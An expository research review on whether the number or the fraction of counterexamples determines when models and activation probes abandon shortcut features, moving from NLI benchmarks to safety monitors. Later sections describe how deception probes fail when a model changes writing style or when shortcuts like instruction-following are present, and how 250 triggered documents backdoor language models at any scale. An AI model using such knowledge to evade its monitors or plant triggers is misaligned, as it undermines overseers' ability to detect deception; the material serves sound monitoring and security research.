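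Pre-training did not help with every shortcut. In QQP, a set of 364,000 question pairs, two questions made of the same words are usually paraphrases. Tu and colleagues found 247 counterexamples (0.07%), such as pairs in which swapping two words changes the meaning. After fine-tuning on QQP, pre-trained BERT scored 36.1% on PAWS, a test made of such pairs, and BERT without pre-training scored 40.6%. QQP has fewer counterexamples than MNLI, but its intended feature also seems harder to learn. Models trained on HANS examples quickly reached 100%, while 11,990 training pairs from PAWS brought them only to about 90%. PAWS sentences are also longer, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2 in HANS.

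One of their experiments comes closer to varying N. They trained BERT on QQP together with three natural language inference datasets, including MNLI, raising the total from 364,000 examples to about 1.34 million. QQP's 247 counterexamples fell from 0.07% to 0.02% of the training data, yet accuracy on PAWS rose from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 of these counterexamples lowered accuracy to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% after removing random pairs from QQP. Removing MNLI's 727 counterexamples changed accuracy hardly more than removing random pairs from MNLI.

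Adding data from a related task therefore did no harm, although it lowered the fraction of counterexamples, and it seems to have helped the model learn from them. But the added examples had their own output layers and did not reward the model for using the shortcut on QQP, so they were not majority examples. The result is still consistent with the hypothesis that the fraction matters, if the fraction is calculated only over examples of the same task.

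### Adding counterexamples to the training data

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to MNLI, about 8% of MNLI's size. The retrained models did very well on HANS, except for one that ignores word order and could not solve some of the cases. The researchers did not establish how many of these pairs were necessary.

They also found that counterexamples can introduce a new shortcut. When they withheld passive sentences with the label "entailment" but kept passive sentences with the opposite label, BERT got every withheld case wrong. It had probably learned that a passive first sentence means "not entailed". Jha and colleagues' networks similarly replaced one shortcut with another when trained on few counterexamples.

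*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) tested much smaller additions. In the most successful version, they took a sentence from MNLI, swapped its subject and object, and labelled the swapped sentence as not following from the original. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs and fine-tuned BERT for three epochs, 15 times for each size. The table gives BERT's accuracy on the HANS cases designed to test for the overlap shortcut. The last column is the mean of the two before it.

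| Pairs added | Relative to MNLI | Correct when entailed | Correct when not entailed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 96% | 28% | 62% |
| 101 | 0.03% | 93% | 46% | 70% |
| 405 | 0.10% | 77% | 71% | 74% |
| 1,215 | 0.31% | 77% | 73% | 75% |

All the added pairs have the label "not entailed", so BERT might have learned only to give that answer more often. In that case, its accuracy would have fallen as much on the entailed pairs as it rose on the others, and the mean would have stayed at 62%. The mean rose by 13 points, so BERT did become better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, although by much less than one would infer from the rise from 28% to 73%.

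A narrower shortcut is the rule that a sentence entails any unbroken string of words within it. With 1,215 added pairs, accuracy on the non-entailed cases for this rule rose from 5% to 23%, but accuracy on the entailed cases fell from 99% to 85%, so the mean rose only from 52% to 54%. A shift toward answering "not entailed" therefore explains nearly all of the improvement on the non-entailed cases. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed at 84%, so that test would not have revealed either change.

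Accuracy on pairs with subject and object swapped rose from 19% to 53% with 101 additions and to 100% with 405, so the critical count for this construction lies between 101 and 405. Accuracy also rose on constructions that were not among the additions, for instance from 33% to 83% on non-entailed cases with relative clauses. Min and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT already represented the grammar and needed only a few examples to connect it with the task. Accuracy on passive sentences rose only from 1% to 13%, and Min and colleagues suspect that BERT's representation of the passive is inadequate.

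The type of counterexample can matter more than the number. With 1,215 pairs made from passive sentences, BERT reached only 31% on the non-entailed overlap cases, less than with 101 swapped pairs. Results can also vary widely by chance between fine-tuning runs. The 19% for swapped pairs without additions is an average over 100 runs, whereas McCoy and colleagues reported 0% for the same kind of pair. A critical count estimated from one or two runs could be badly wrong.

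The training set size, N, grew by at most 0.3% in these experiments, so they do not show whether the number or the fraction of counterexamples matters. The larger addition by McCoy and colleagues increased N by 8%, but they did not compare it with additions of other sizes.

### Training on counterexamples afterwards

A developer can also train a model on the original data first and on counterexamples afterwards. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used this procedure to find out why models fail on challenge sets, which are tests designed to expose particular weaknesses. They fine-tuned a trained model on up to 1,000 examples from a challenge set, then tested it on both the original and the challenge data. If a few examples close the performance gap between the two, the original data probably lacked such cases, but if the model does not improve, the weakness is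 probably in the model.

The models for natural language inference were older networks without BERT's kind of pre-training. On two of five challenge sets, further training on 100 examples closed more than 90% of the gap between one model's accuracy on the original test and on the challenge set, while its accuracy on the original test remained high. Both sets add an irrelevant phrase such as "and true is true" to the second sentence, so the model may have learned little more than to ignore the phrase. On sets with spelling errors or mismatched lengths, further training did not significantly improve accuracy.

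A small critical count can be misleading. On a set of problems about numbers, one model closed the entire gap with 100 examples but became much worse on the original test. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules, based on where the phrases "more than" and "less than" occur, label 82% of these problems correctly. The model had probably learned such rules instead of arithmetic.

Pre-trained models can also improve on one test while getting worse on another. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports that RoBERTa-large did better on altered test examples but worse on the original ones after further training on 100 to 300 altered examples about tables.

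This procedure cannot separate the effect of number from the effect of fraction, because the fraction depends on whether one counts all the training data or only the second stage. A hundred counterexamples are less than 0.03% of all the data the model has trained on, but 100% of the second stage. Because that stage contains no majority examples to push the model back towards the shortcut, a developer might need fewer counterexamples if she presents them last than if she mixes them into the original data, although she then risks losing accuracy on ordinary inputs.

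### How the need falls with more pre-training

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) mixed counterexamples into the training data and varied the amount of pre-training. Its dataset, MSGS, pairs four linguistic features with five surface features, giving 20 tasks. In one task, the intended feature is whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the shortcut is whether the sentence contains the word "the". Without counterexamples, both rules fit all the training data.

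They then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences (10, 30 or 100 sentences) with counterexamples of both kinds, which they call inoculating data. Each run lasted five epochs, so 10 counterexamples gave 50 exposures. The test sentences came from different templates. The score was the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic feature, which is 1 for a model that always follows the linguistic rule and −1 for one that always follows the surface rule.

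The researchers pre-trained 12 RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words. The table shows the point at which models began to follow the linguistic rule more often than the alternative, across all 20 tasks combined.

| Words of pre-training text | Share of counterexamples at the switch | Number among 10,000 |
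|---|---|---|
| 1 million | not complete at 1% | more than 100, if any number |
| 10 million | 0.3% to 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | 0.3% to 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 0.1% to 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | already under way at 0% | close to 0 |

Going from 100 million to 1 billion words lowered the critical count by a factor of roughly three, though the steps are too coarse for a precise estimate. For an ideal learner that estimates the error rate of the labels, the initial preference for the surface rule would have fallen from 200–560 nats to 80–200 nats. The same calculation gave about 11,000 nats for Jha and colleagues' networks. The comparison is loose because the features differ, but it fits the idea that pre-training mainly changes how strongly a model initially prefers the shortcut.

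The models' learning to detect the linguistic features does not fully explain the drop. Warstadt and colleagues also trained each model to classify sentences by a single feature, with no competing surface rule. Models pre-trained on 100 million words could learn all four linguistic features, and models pre-trained on less could learn two. Yet these models preferred the surface rule when both it and a linguistic feature fitted the data. Models preferred linguistic features only after pre-training on far more text.

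The results behind these averages differ greatly between tasks. Most models did not rely on sentence length even without counterexamples, but they were strongly biased towards capitalisation. When the intended feature was an irregular past tense and the shortcut was capitalisation, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100, and those pretrained on 1 million never adopted the intended feature. When the shortcut was the word "the", RoBERTa-base usually needed no counterexamples.

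The models also differed in more than the amount of pre-training text. Those pre-trained on 1 million words had 45 million parameters, while the rest had 125 million, and RoBERTa-base was trained on additional kinds of text. The trend from 10 million to 1 billion words is the easiest to attribute to the amount of text, because those models share an architecture and their text comes from the same two sources.

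Every run used 10,000 training sentences, so the experiment can't show whether RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples or needed counterexamples to make up 0.1% of the data. Researchers could easily test this by varying the size of the training set, because a program generates the MSGS sentences from templates.

### Predicting the switch from extractability

If pre-training changes how easily a model can use each feature, then measuring extractability before fine-tuning should predict how many counterexamples the model needs. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. Like Jha and colleagues, they measured extractability in bits. They trained a classifier on successively larger blocks of labelled examples and added up the bits needed to transmit each next block's labels, given the classifier's predictions. They then divided the total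 for the shortcut by the total for the intended feature to get the relative extractability, which is above 1 if the intended feature is easier to extract.

The first experiment repeated the number-sequence task with a small LSTM, using 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. Detecting a 1 was slightly easier than detecting the shortcut, a 2, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the examples (200) were counterexamples. Detecting that the first and last numbers were equal took about a thousand times as many bits as detecting a 2. On that task, the network still failed when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

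The language experiments used BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, T5 and an LSTM with pre-trained word vectors, all fine-tuned to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The 20 pairs of features came from three areas of grammar. In one pair, the intended feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is grammatical and has the shortcut. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence a counterexample, because it is now ungrammatical but still has the shortcut.

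Each training set began with 2,000 sentences. Counterexamples made up 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the data. If the total stayed at 2,000, the nonzero shares were about 2, 20, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 sentences. A model's switching point was the lowest share at which its F-score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, exceeded 0.99.

The switching point was lower when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering of the 20 pairs. In most cases, relative extractability was a better predictor than the extractability of either feature alone. When the intended feature was clearly easier to extract, the models followed it without any counterexamples, but some pairs required a large share of them. Pre-training can therefore reduce the critical count to zero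 for one pair of features and leave it high for another.

A model may still have passed this test without relying on the intended feature alone. Lovering and colleagues added only counterexamples that had the shortcut without the intended feature, and their language tests also left out examples that had the intended feature without the shortcut. A model that required both features before it answered "grammatical" would have scored perfectly. MSGS avoids this by including both kinds of counterexample.

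The switching point also depends on details of the fine-tuning. T5 needed more counterexamples than the other transformers, possibly because the researchers gave it a new classification layer instead of having it answer in text, as it had done in pre-training. The correlations also do not prove that extractability causes the switch. The researchers suggest testing this by first training a model on a related task to make the intended feature more extractable, and then checking whether the model needs fewer counterexamples. The 2026 feature-strength study extends the comparison by using the same features for probes and fine-tuned models.

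The number of training examples was constant within each language experiment, so ranking the pairs by the number of counterexamples would give the same order as ranking them by the fraction, and the correlations would not change. The number-sequence task had a hundred times as many examples, but it also used different features and a different model.

### Newer models

The trend in MSGS suggests that current models, which have far more pre-training, should need very few counterexamples when the intended feature is a simple grammatical one. The trend is less informative about tasks that models still find difficult. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares three ways of fine-tuning Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, at "spurious ratios" (presumably the share of training examples that contain the shortcut) of 10% and 90%.

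Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. On one instruction-following task, average accuracy after this training fell from 40.1% at the lower ratio to 37.1% at the higher. All three models did worse at the higher ratio, the largest by 4.2 points and the smallest by 1.6, so greater size did not prevent the drop. On another task, models trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning scored 0% at both ratios. They had not learned the task, so their scores cannot be used to measure the shortcut's effect.

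Two ratios are too few to locate a critical count, let alone to separate the effect of number from that of fraction. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs on rare triggers do vary the amount of other data independently of the number of trigger examples.

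## Probes and fine-tuned models compared on the same features

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so counterexamples can alter both how the model represents a text and how it uses that representation. A linear probe can only use the activations the model already produces. Developers like probes as monitors because they add almost no compute when the model is already processing a conversation. The 2026 feature-strength study, the source of the running example of Spanish code and English prose, trained both kinds of classifier on the same texts and tested whether the number or the fraction of counterexamples matters.

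### One strength for each feature

The researchers defined 37 yes-or-no features of a text. Some are mechanical, such as whether the text contains code. Others concern style (Spanish or English, formal or casual), structure (story or explanation) or content (true or false claims, harmful or harmless advice). The rest are exact marks that a program adds, such as the planted word "walnut", or leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. The 37 features form 666 pairs, and for 663 of these, all four combinations of yes and no are possible. For each of the 663 pairs, the researchers trained classifiers on texts where the two features had the same answer and tested them on texts where the answers differed. They then swapped the training and test conditions, for a total of 1,326 contests.

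Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each feature separately. Both classes used the same list of topics, so topic could not serve as a third cue. The classifiers used the language model Qwen3-1.7B. Fine-tuning trained the whole model to read a passage and answer X or Y. One linear probe used the model's activations averaged over the passage, and another used the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

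The researchers scored each contest by averaging the log-odds in favour of one feature over the other across the two held-out cells. They found that a single number per feature, its strength, predicts most of these scores. As with Elo ratings in chess, the expected margin depends only on the difference between the two strengths. When the researchers fitted the strengths to every pair but one and then predicted the missing pair, they picked the right winner for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. When one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes. Text length, topic and paragraph layout predicted the winner little better than chance.

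Language and leetspeak, which affect the whole passage, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A developer who trains a monitor for lying is therefore especially likely to end up with one that detects something else, and she may also have few examples of lying to correct it with.

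On 100 pairs, four other models with 7 to 32 billion parameters gave almost the same probe ranking as the small model (rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99) and a similar fine-tuning ranking (0.82 to 0.92). With fine-tuning, the safety-related features were all stronger in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, but only harmful advice was much stronger.

### Where the two methods differ

A feature that is strong for a probe is not always strong for fine-tuning, and the rank correlation between the two sets of strengths was 0.63. A feature's strength for the probe closely followed its activation difference, which is how far the feature moves the average activation. Fine-tuned models gave much more weight to planted marks than the marks' activation differences would suggest. The researchers could not establish why, but they suspect that fine-tuning uses the model's attention to pick out a cue that occupies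 only a few tokens, whereas averaging over the passage dilutes it. Activation differences at the last token of the prompt predicted fine-tuning strength better, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

Fine-tuned models also usually relied more on the intended feature when the prompt named it ("classify the passage by how many specific numeric figures it uses"). The averaged probe barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced the passage's activations. This seems to conflict with *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), which reports that prompts made probes significantly more accurate at moderation, question answering and sentiment classification. But those tasks presumably had no second feature that fitted the labels equally well, so a prompt could help just by making the intended feature clearer.

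Exaggerating the weaker feature, for instance by making every sentence an outrageous lie, also affected fine-tuned models much more than probes, with average shifts of 3.7 and 0.22 nats. The winning feature changed in only one of the 663 probe contests, compared with 58% of the near-ties under fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning was less predictable in other ways. A model trained to separate confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but when trained to separate confident, sad texts from hedged, happy ones, it learned confidence. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of fine-tuning runs collapsed and gave the same answer to nearly every input. Counterexamples work by bringing a weak feature up to the strength of a strong one, so runs may also collapse near the critical count, which could make that count harder to measure.

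### The counterexample experiment and the third cell

The researchers also added counterexamples from both held-out cells to the training data, treating the weaker feature as the intended one. They report that the number of counterexamples, rather than the fraction, matters for both fine-tuning and probes.

They state this in a single sentence and do not give the values of k and N in the text. The strength of the evidence depends on those values. If N varied by a factor of two, a critical count that grows as the square root of N would rise by 41% and could easily look constant. For fine-tuning, the result at least agrees with Jha and colleagues' runs on up to 10 million sequences.

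The researchers rate the study slightly below a mid-programme update from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. A human designed the experiments, but an automated system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did much of the work, and the researchers did not review the code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but give the overall story around an 80% chance of being right. They worry most about how the passages were generated. The counterexample result is in the appendix, which they call rougher than the main text.

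A second experiment added a full cell of one kind of counterexample to the training data and tested the classifier on the other kind. In the running example, the classifier would train on Spanish code, English prose and Spanish prose, and be tested on English code. Across the 663 pairs, adding the counterexamples moved nearly every classifier towards the intended feature, typically by 10 to 20 nats. In 69% of cases, this was enough for the classifier to get the held-out cell right.

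The remedy failed systematically when the shortcut was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended feature. Most of the failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying. The third cell also had almost no effect when the shortcut was a transformation of the whole text, such as leetspeak.

If the cells were equally large, counterexamples made up a third of the training data, so neither their number nor their fraction was small. But with only one kind of counterexample, a faulty rule can still fit the training data, as it did for Jha and colleagues' small networks. Pre-training may explain the higher success rate here. For the pairs that failed, more texts from the third cell would probably not have helped, and the developer would need some from the fourth.

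### A mean-difference probe depends on the fraction

The researchers explain the probe results with a simple model of the activations. In the running example, let the vector c be the activation difference between code and prose, and the vector s the difference between Spanish and English, with squared lengths |c|² and |s|². In this model, a text's averaged activation is a baseline, plus c/2 for code or minus c/2 for prose, plus s/2 for Spanish or minus s/2 for English.

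A mean-difference probe scores a text by how far its activation lies along the line from the average of one class to the average of the other. Without counterexamples, the averages for Spanish code and English prose differ by c + s. English code lies at (c − s)/2 from the midpoint, so its score is

½(c − s)·(c + s) = ½(|c|² − |s|²).

The probe therefore follows whichever feature has the larger activation difference. The margin is a difference between two numbers, one per feature, so a single strength per feature can predict which one the probe will follow. The researchers used a logistic probe but argue that its strong regularisation makes it behave approximately like a mean-difference probe.

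The same model implies a threshold for counterexamples, and it contradicts their report. Suppose a fraction q = k/N of the texts are counterexamples, half of each kind, and the classes are balanced. A share q of the code is now in English, so the language component of the average for code shrinks from s/2 to (1 − 2q)s/2. The component for prose shrinks in the same way, and the class averages differ by c + (1 − 2q)s. If c and s are perpendicular, the score of English code becomes

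½(|c|² − (1 − 2q)|s|²),

which is positive only when

k/N > ½(1 − |c|²/|s|²).

This threshold is a fraction of the data. If |s|² is twice |c|², the probe switches to the intended feature when counterexamples exceed 25%, which means more than 250 of 1,000 texts or 25,000 of 100,000. If |s|² is four times |c|², the threshold is 37.5%, the same as for the first step of gradient descent with a shortcut of twice the scale. If |s|² is 10% larger than |c|², the threshold is about 4.5%.

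If c and s are not perpendicular, the threshold also depends on which diagonal supplies the training data. For example, if |s|² is twice |c|² and the dot product c·s is half of |c|², the threshold rises from 25% to 33%. Reversing the correlation (English code against Spanish prose) changes the sign of the dot product and lowers the threshold to 20%. Without counterexamples, the cross terms cancel, so the two diagonals give the same result, as the researchers found for most probes.

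For the third-cell test, with three cells of equal size and the cut-off midway between the class averages, the same calculation predicts that the probe will label English code correctly only if |s|² is less than 4/3 times |c|². If |s|² is more than four times |c|², the probe will also mislabel the Spanish prose it was trained on.

### Why a logistic probe can behave differently

The study's main results cannot show whether this threshold applies to its probes. Without counterexamples, logistic regression and the maximum-margin classifier point along c + s in this simple model, as the mean-difference probe does. The explanation's success on 663 perfectly correlated pairs is therefore compatible with several kinds of probe, which point in different directions only when the training data contains counterexamples.

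A mean-difference probe gives every text the same influence. Logistic regression does so only under a very strong penalty, which keeps all its probabilities near one half. Under a weaker penalty, the majority examples lose their influence once the probe fits them, as in the two-feature model of gradient training.

With a summed loss, the amount of data determines which case applies, whereas an averaged loss again gives a constant critical fraction. For a summed loss and |s|² = 2|c|², with the features coded as ±1 and ±√2, the critical count satisfies

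k = (λ/4) ln(2N/(3k) − 5/3).

When λ is much larger than N, the solution approaches k/N = 25%, as for the mean-difference probe. The count grows only slowly when N is large compared with λ.

A third option is to whiten the activations, which means shrinking directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot. Counterexamples create such variation. Without them, all the code is in Spanish, but with a fraction q in English, the variance along s within each class rises by q(1 − q)|s|². If all other variation has variance σ² in every direction, the whitened probe follows the intended feature when

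|c|²/σ² > (1 − 2q)|s|² / (σ² + q(1 − q)|s|²).

N again does not appear in the formula, so the threshold is still a fraction, but a much smaller one. The table compares the critical counts of the three probes when |s|² = 2|c|². The logistic probe has λ = 1,000, and the whitened probe has |c| = 5σ.

| Probe | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 25 | 250 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
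| Whitened mean difference | 2 | 19 | 188 | 1,885 |
| Logistic, summed loss | 24 | 179 | 574 | 1,035 |

The logistic probe behaves almost like the mean-difference probe between 100 and 1,000 texts, where its critical count rises more than sevenfold. Between 10,000 and 100,000 texts, the count less than doubles while the critical fraction falls from 5.7% to 1.0%. Two researchers using the same software could reach opposite conclusions about whether the number or the fraction matters because one had more data. However, the calculation leaves out memorisation, which is easy for a probe when the activations have more dimensions than there are training texts.

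The reported count effect is therefore plausible for a logistic probe, but only if the mean-difference explanation fails once there are counterexamples. An experiment that takes little compute could settle this. A researcher would store the activations of 100,000 texts for each of several dozen pairs, measure |c|², |s|² and c·s, and calculate each pair's predicted threshold before training anything. She would then train all three probes at N = 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, doubling k at each step, and run the logistic probe with both a summed and an averaged loss. If the critical fractions match the predictions at every N, the fraction matters, and the study's count result is wrong or comes from too narrow a range of N. If the logistic probe's critical count levels off as N grows while the mean-difference probe's keeps rising, the count result and the explanation of the perfectly correlated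 pairs can both be correct.

### A handful of positive examples

Developers of monitors often face a related shortage, with many examples of ordinary behaviour but very few of the behaviour they want to catch. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (FAR.AI, 2026), Tyagi and Heimersheim tested how well probes cope with this. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9b to detect spam emails, and on those of Llama-3.3-70B to detect dishonest answers. Each training set had between 1 and 150 positive examples, with either the same number of negatives or far more (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

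The main measure was AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive above a random negative. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Another measure was recall, the share of positives that the probe identifies, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table shows how much the larger set of negatives changed the results of the five best probes on average.

| Test | Change with 1–10 positives (AUC / recall) | Change with 50–150 positives (AUC / recall) |
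|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 / +0.093 | 0.000 / +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 / +0.034 | +0.007 / +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | +0.012 / −0.031 | −0.011 / −0.059 |

One positive among 1,750 negatives makes up 0.06% of the data, compared with 50% in a balanced set. Diluting the positives by a factor of almost 900 did not hurt performance on the original task and usually improved it. Recall fell on text messages, where the spam was of a different kind from the training data.

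This is weaker evidence than it first appears that the number of rare examples matters and their fraction does not. In the linear probes, Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted the loss so that both classes had equal total influence, which keeps the effective fraction of positives at 50% however many negatives there are. Their cosine-similarity probes compare a text with the average of each class, and the size of a class does not affect its average. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, have no class weights among their listed settings, and they had lower AUC with the imbalanced data. AUC also ignores the cut-off, so it would not reveal a probe that had merely become less likely to label any text as spam.

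Adding more of the abundant data has a different effect when positives are rare than when counterexamples are rare. An extra majority example of Spanish code strengthens the probe's reliance on the language. An extra ordinary email does not favor any particular feature, and it may even act as a counterexample. If the only three spam emails in the training set all mention money, the probe could learn to detect money instead of spam, but many of the 1,750 ordinary emails will mention money too. Those emails are one of the two kinds of counterexample. The other kind is spam that does not mention money, which extra ordinary emails cannot provide, and this may be partly why the benefit did not carry over fully to text messages.

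*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes often classify accurately while relying heavily on spurious correlations, even when trained on classes of equal size.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to write additional spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positives with this synthetic spam raised the five best probes' AUC by 0.026 and their recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the real examples would have. Tripling the positives worked best on average across all 13 types of probe. Ten or twenty times as many positives made the results worse, especially when there were very few real ones. Some of the generated emails were nearly identical, so, like repeated examples, they raised the count without adding much evidence.

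Larger models tended to need fewer positive examples. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this trend was clearest with 1 to 10 examples, though it had exceptions. All these figures are probably optimistic for behaviour that is hard to recognise, because spam is easy for a language model to recognise and the researchers kept only emails that the model could classify correctly.

### How many cases a monitor needs

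*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) gives the most detailed counts. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction, and tested them on 14 other datasets, each representing a different kind of conversation. His main measure is the half-gain size, the number of training examples that gives a probe half of its eventual improvement. The median across all learning curves was 22 examples for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, and 164 for instruction-following.

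The difference is mostly in how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation works on another. For each kind, Checkervarty compared training on that kind alone with training on a mixture of all kinds. The table gives medians for the synthetic data, except in the last row, which gives the range across the four language models that wrote the conversations.

| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction-following |
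|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of conversation | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Half-gain size, training on the tested kind alone | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| How many times more a mixture needs | about 1 | about 2 | about 5 |
| AUC when trained on one kind and tested on the others | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Examples until further doubling adds at most 0.01 AUC | 110–170 | 110–350 | 350 to over 590 |

The instruction-following column bears on whether number or fraction matters more. In a mixture of six kinds of examples, about a sixth are of the kind the test uses. If training on the mixture takes about five times as many examples to reach the same performance as training on that kind alone, both sets contain nearly the same number of relevant examples, even though these make up 17% of one and 100% of the other. The number of relevant examples therefore predicts performance much better than their share does. However, the other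 five kinds don't reward a shortcut as majority examples do, so this is evidence about dilution by unhelpful data, not by data that teach the wrong rule.

Checkervarty suggests estimating a data budget in advance by generating K kinds of conversation, training a probe on one kind and measuring its AUC on the others. If this AUC is T, a mixture needs about 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T) times as many examples as a single kind. For instruction-following, the formula gives a factor of 3, but the measured factor was 5. On real conversations, the estimate was within a factor of two for 12 of the 14 datasets.

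Deception seems more like instruction-following than like high-stakes situations. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the best single probe for all types of deception raised AUC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type after seeing the results raised it by 0.108. A developer may therefore need a separate small set of examples for each type of deception she wants to detect.

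A small number of real examples can also correct a probe trained on synthetic data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations, then for 20 more epochs on real examples from the setting where the probes would be used. As few as 32 real examples, or 640 exposures over the 20 epochs, improved performance significantly. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples. As with fine-tuning on challenge sets, the real examples came last, so 32 may be too few if they are mixed into the original data.

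None of these studies deliberately set a strong shortcut against the intended feature. Recent tests of deception probes do, and they show that such shortcuts are common. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built conflict cases for eight published probes. In one set, the model is told to put its answer in square brackets. The correct answer breaks this rule and the false answer follows it, so a probe that detects obedience to instructions will label the true answer a lie. The other two sets separate truth from how likely the model is to give an answer, and from the beliefs of a character the model is playing. Every probe failed at least one of the three tests. The researchers then trained a linear probe on simple facts together with answers that conflict with an instruction. It passed all three tests, including those for which the instruction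 conflicts were not direct counterexamples.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested whether deception probes still work when a model changes its writing style. The probes separated honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly, but in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 their mean AUC fell to 0.485 when the model wrote in the style of a pirate, a poet or one of six other characters. After Kumar added examples in four of these styles to the training data and moved the probe to another layer, AUC on the other four styles reached 0.983. Most of the recovery came from the change of layer, since a probe at the new layer scored 0.921 without the extra styles. The added examples account for the remaining rise of 0.062. Kumar tested only one amount of added data, so the experiment does not identify a critical count.

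Kumar labelled an answer deceptive if the system prompt had told the model to lie, but the model answered truthfully anyway in 29% to 41% of these cases. The probe flagged those answers just as reliably as the real lies, so it had probably learned another shortcut, which was to detect the instruction to lie. Adding more styles cannot correct this, because every truthful answer to a prompt that asks for lies is wrongly labelled deceptive. The dataset already contains hundreds of potential counterexamples, and relabelling them would take less work than collecting new ones.

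Class proportions matter more when there are no labels, because a developer can give rare examples more weight only if she knows which ones they are. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods for finding a distinction in unlabelled activations, using sequences of computer commands that were either safe or malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only one method exceeded an AUC of 0.75, and it learned from a separate set of easy labelled examples.

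A researcher who has labels can make good use of a few dozen counterexamples. Suppose she has 50 counterexamples, 25 of each kind, and 9,950 majority examples, and that |s|² is twice |c|². A mean-difference probe will follow the shortcut, because counterexamples make up only 0.5% of the data, far below the threshold of 25%. To pass the threshold, she could discard all but 149 of the majority examples, or keep them all and give each counterexample a weight of at least 67 when computing the class averages. With a weight of 199, the counterexamples count for as much as the majority examples, and the shortcut drops out of the difference between the averages. But the probe still has only 50 distinct counterexamples, and any accidental property they share also gets a weight of 199.

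## Rare triggers in language-model training

Experiments on backdoors vary the amount of other data far more widely than most experiments on counterexamples do. The distinction between number and fraction matters for security because an attacker who slips documents into a training corpus does not control the size of the corpus. A larger corpus is harder to attack only if success depends on the fraction of poisoned documents rather than their number.

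### 250 documents in every corpus

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that has learned the backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output (roughly, how improbable the text is) and counted the attack as successful if the rise was more than 50.

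Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest also trained on half and double that amount. The table shows the share of each corpus that 250 poisoned documents make up, at an average of 1,680 tokens per document.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6, 12 and 24 billion | 0.0070%, 0.0035% and 0.0018% |
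| 2 billion | 20, 40 and 80 billion | 0.0021%, 0.0011% and 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents. It did not succeed with 100, even in the smallest models, where 100 documents are a much larger share of the training text than 250 are in the largest.

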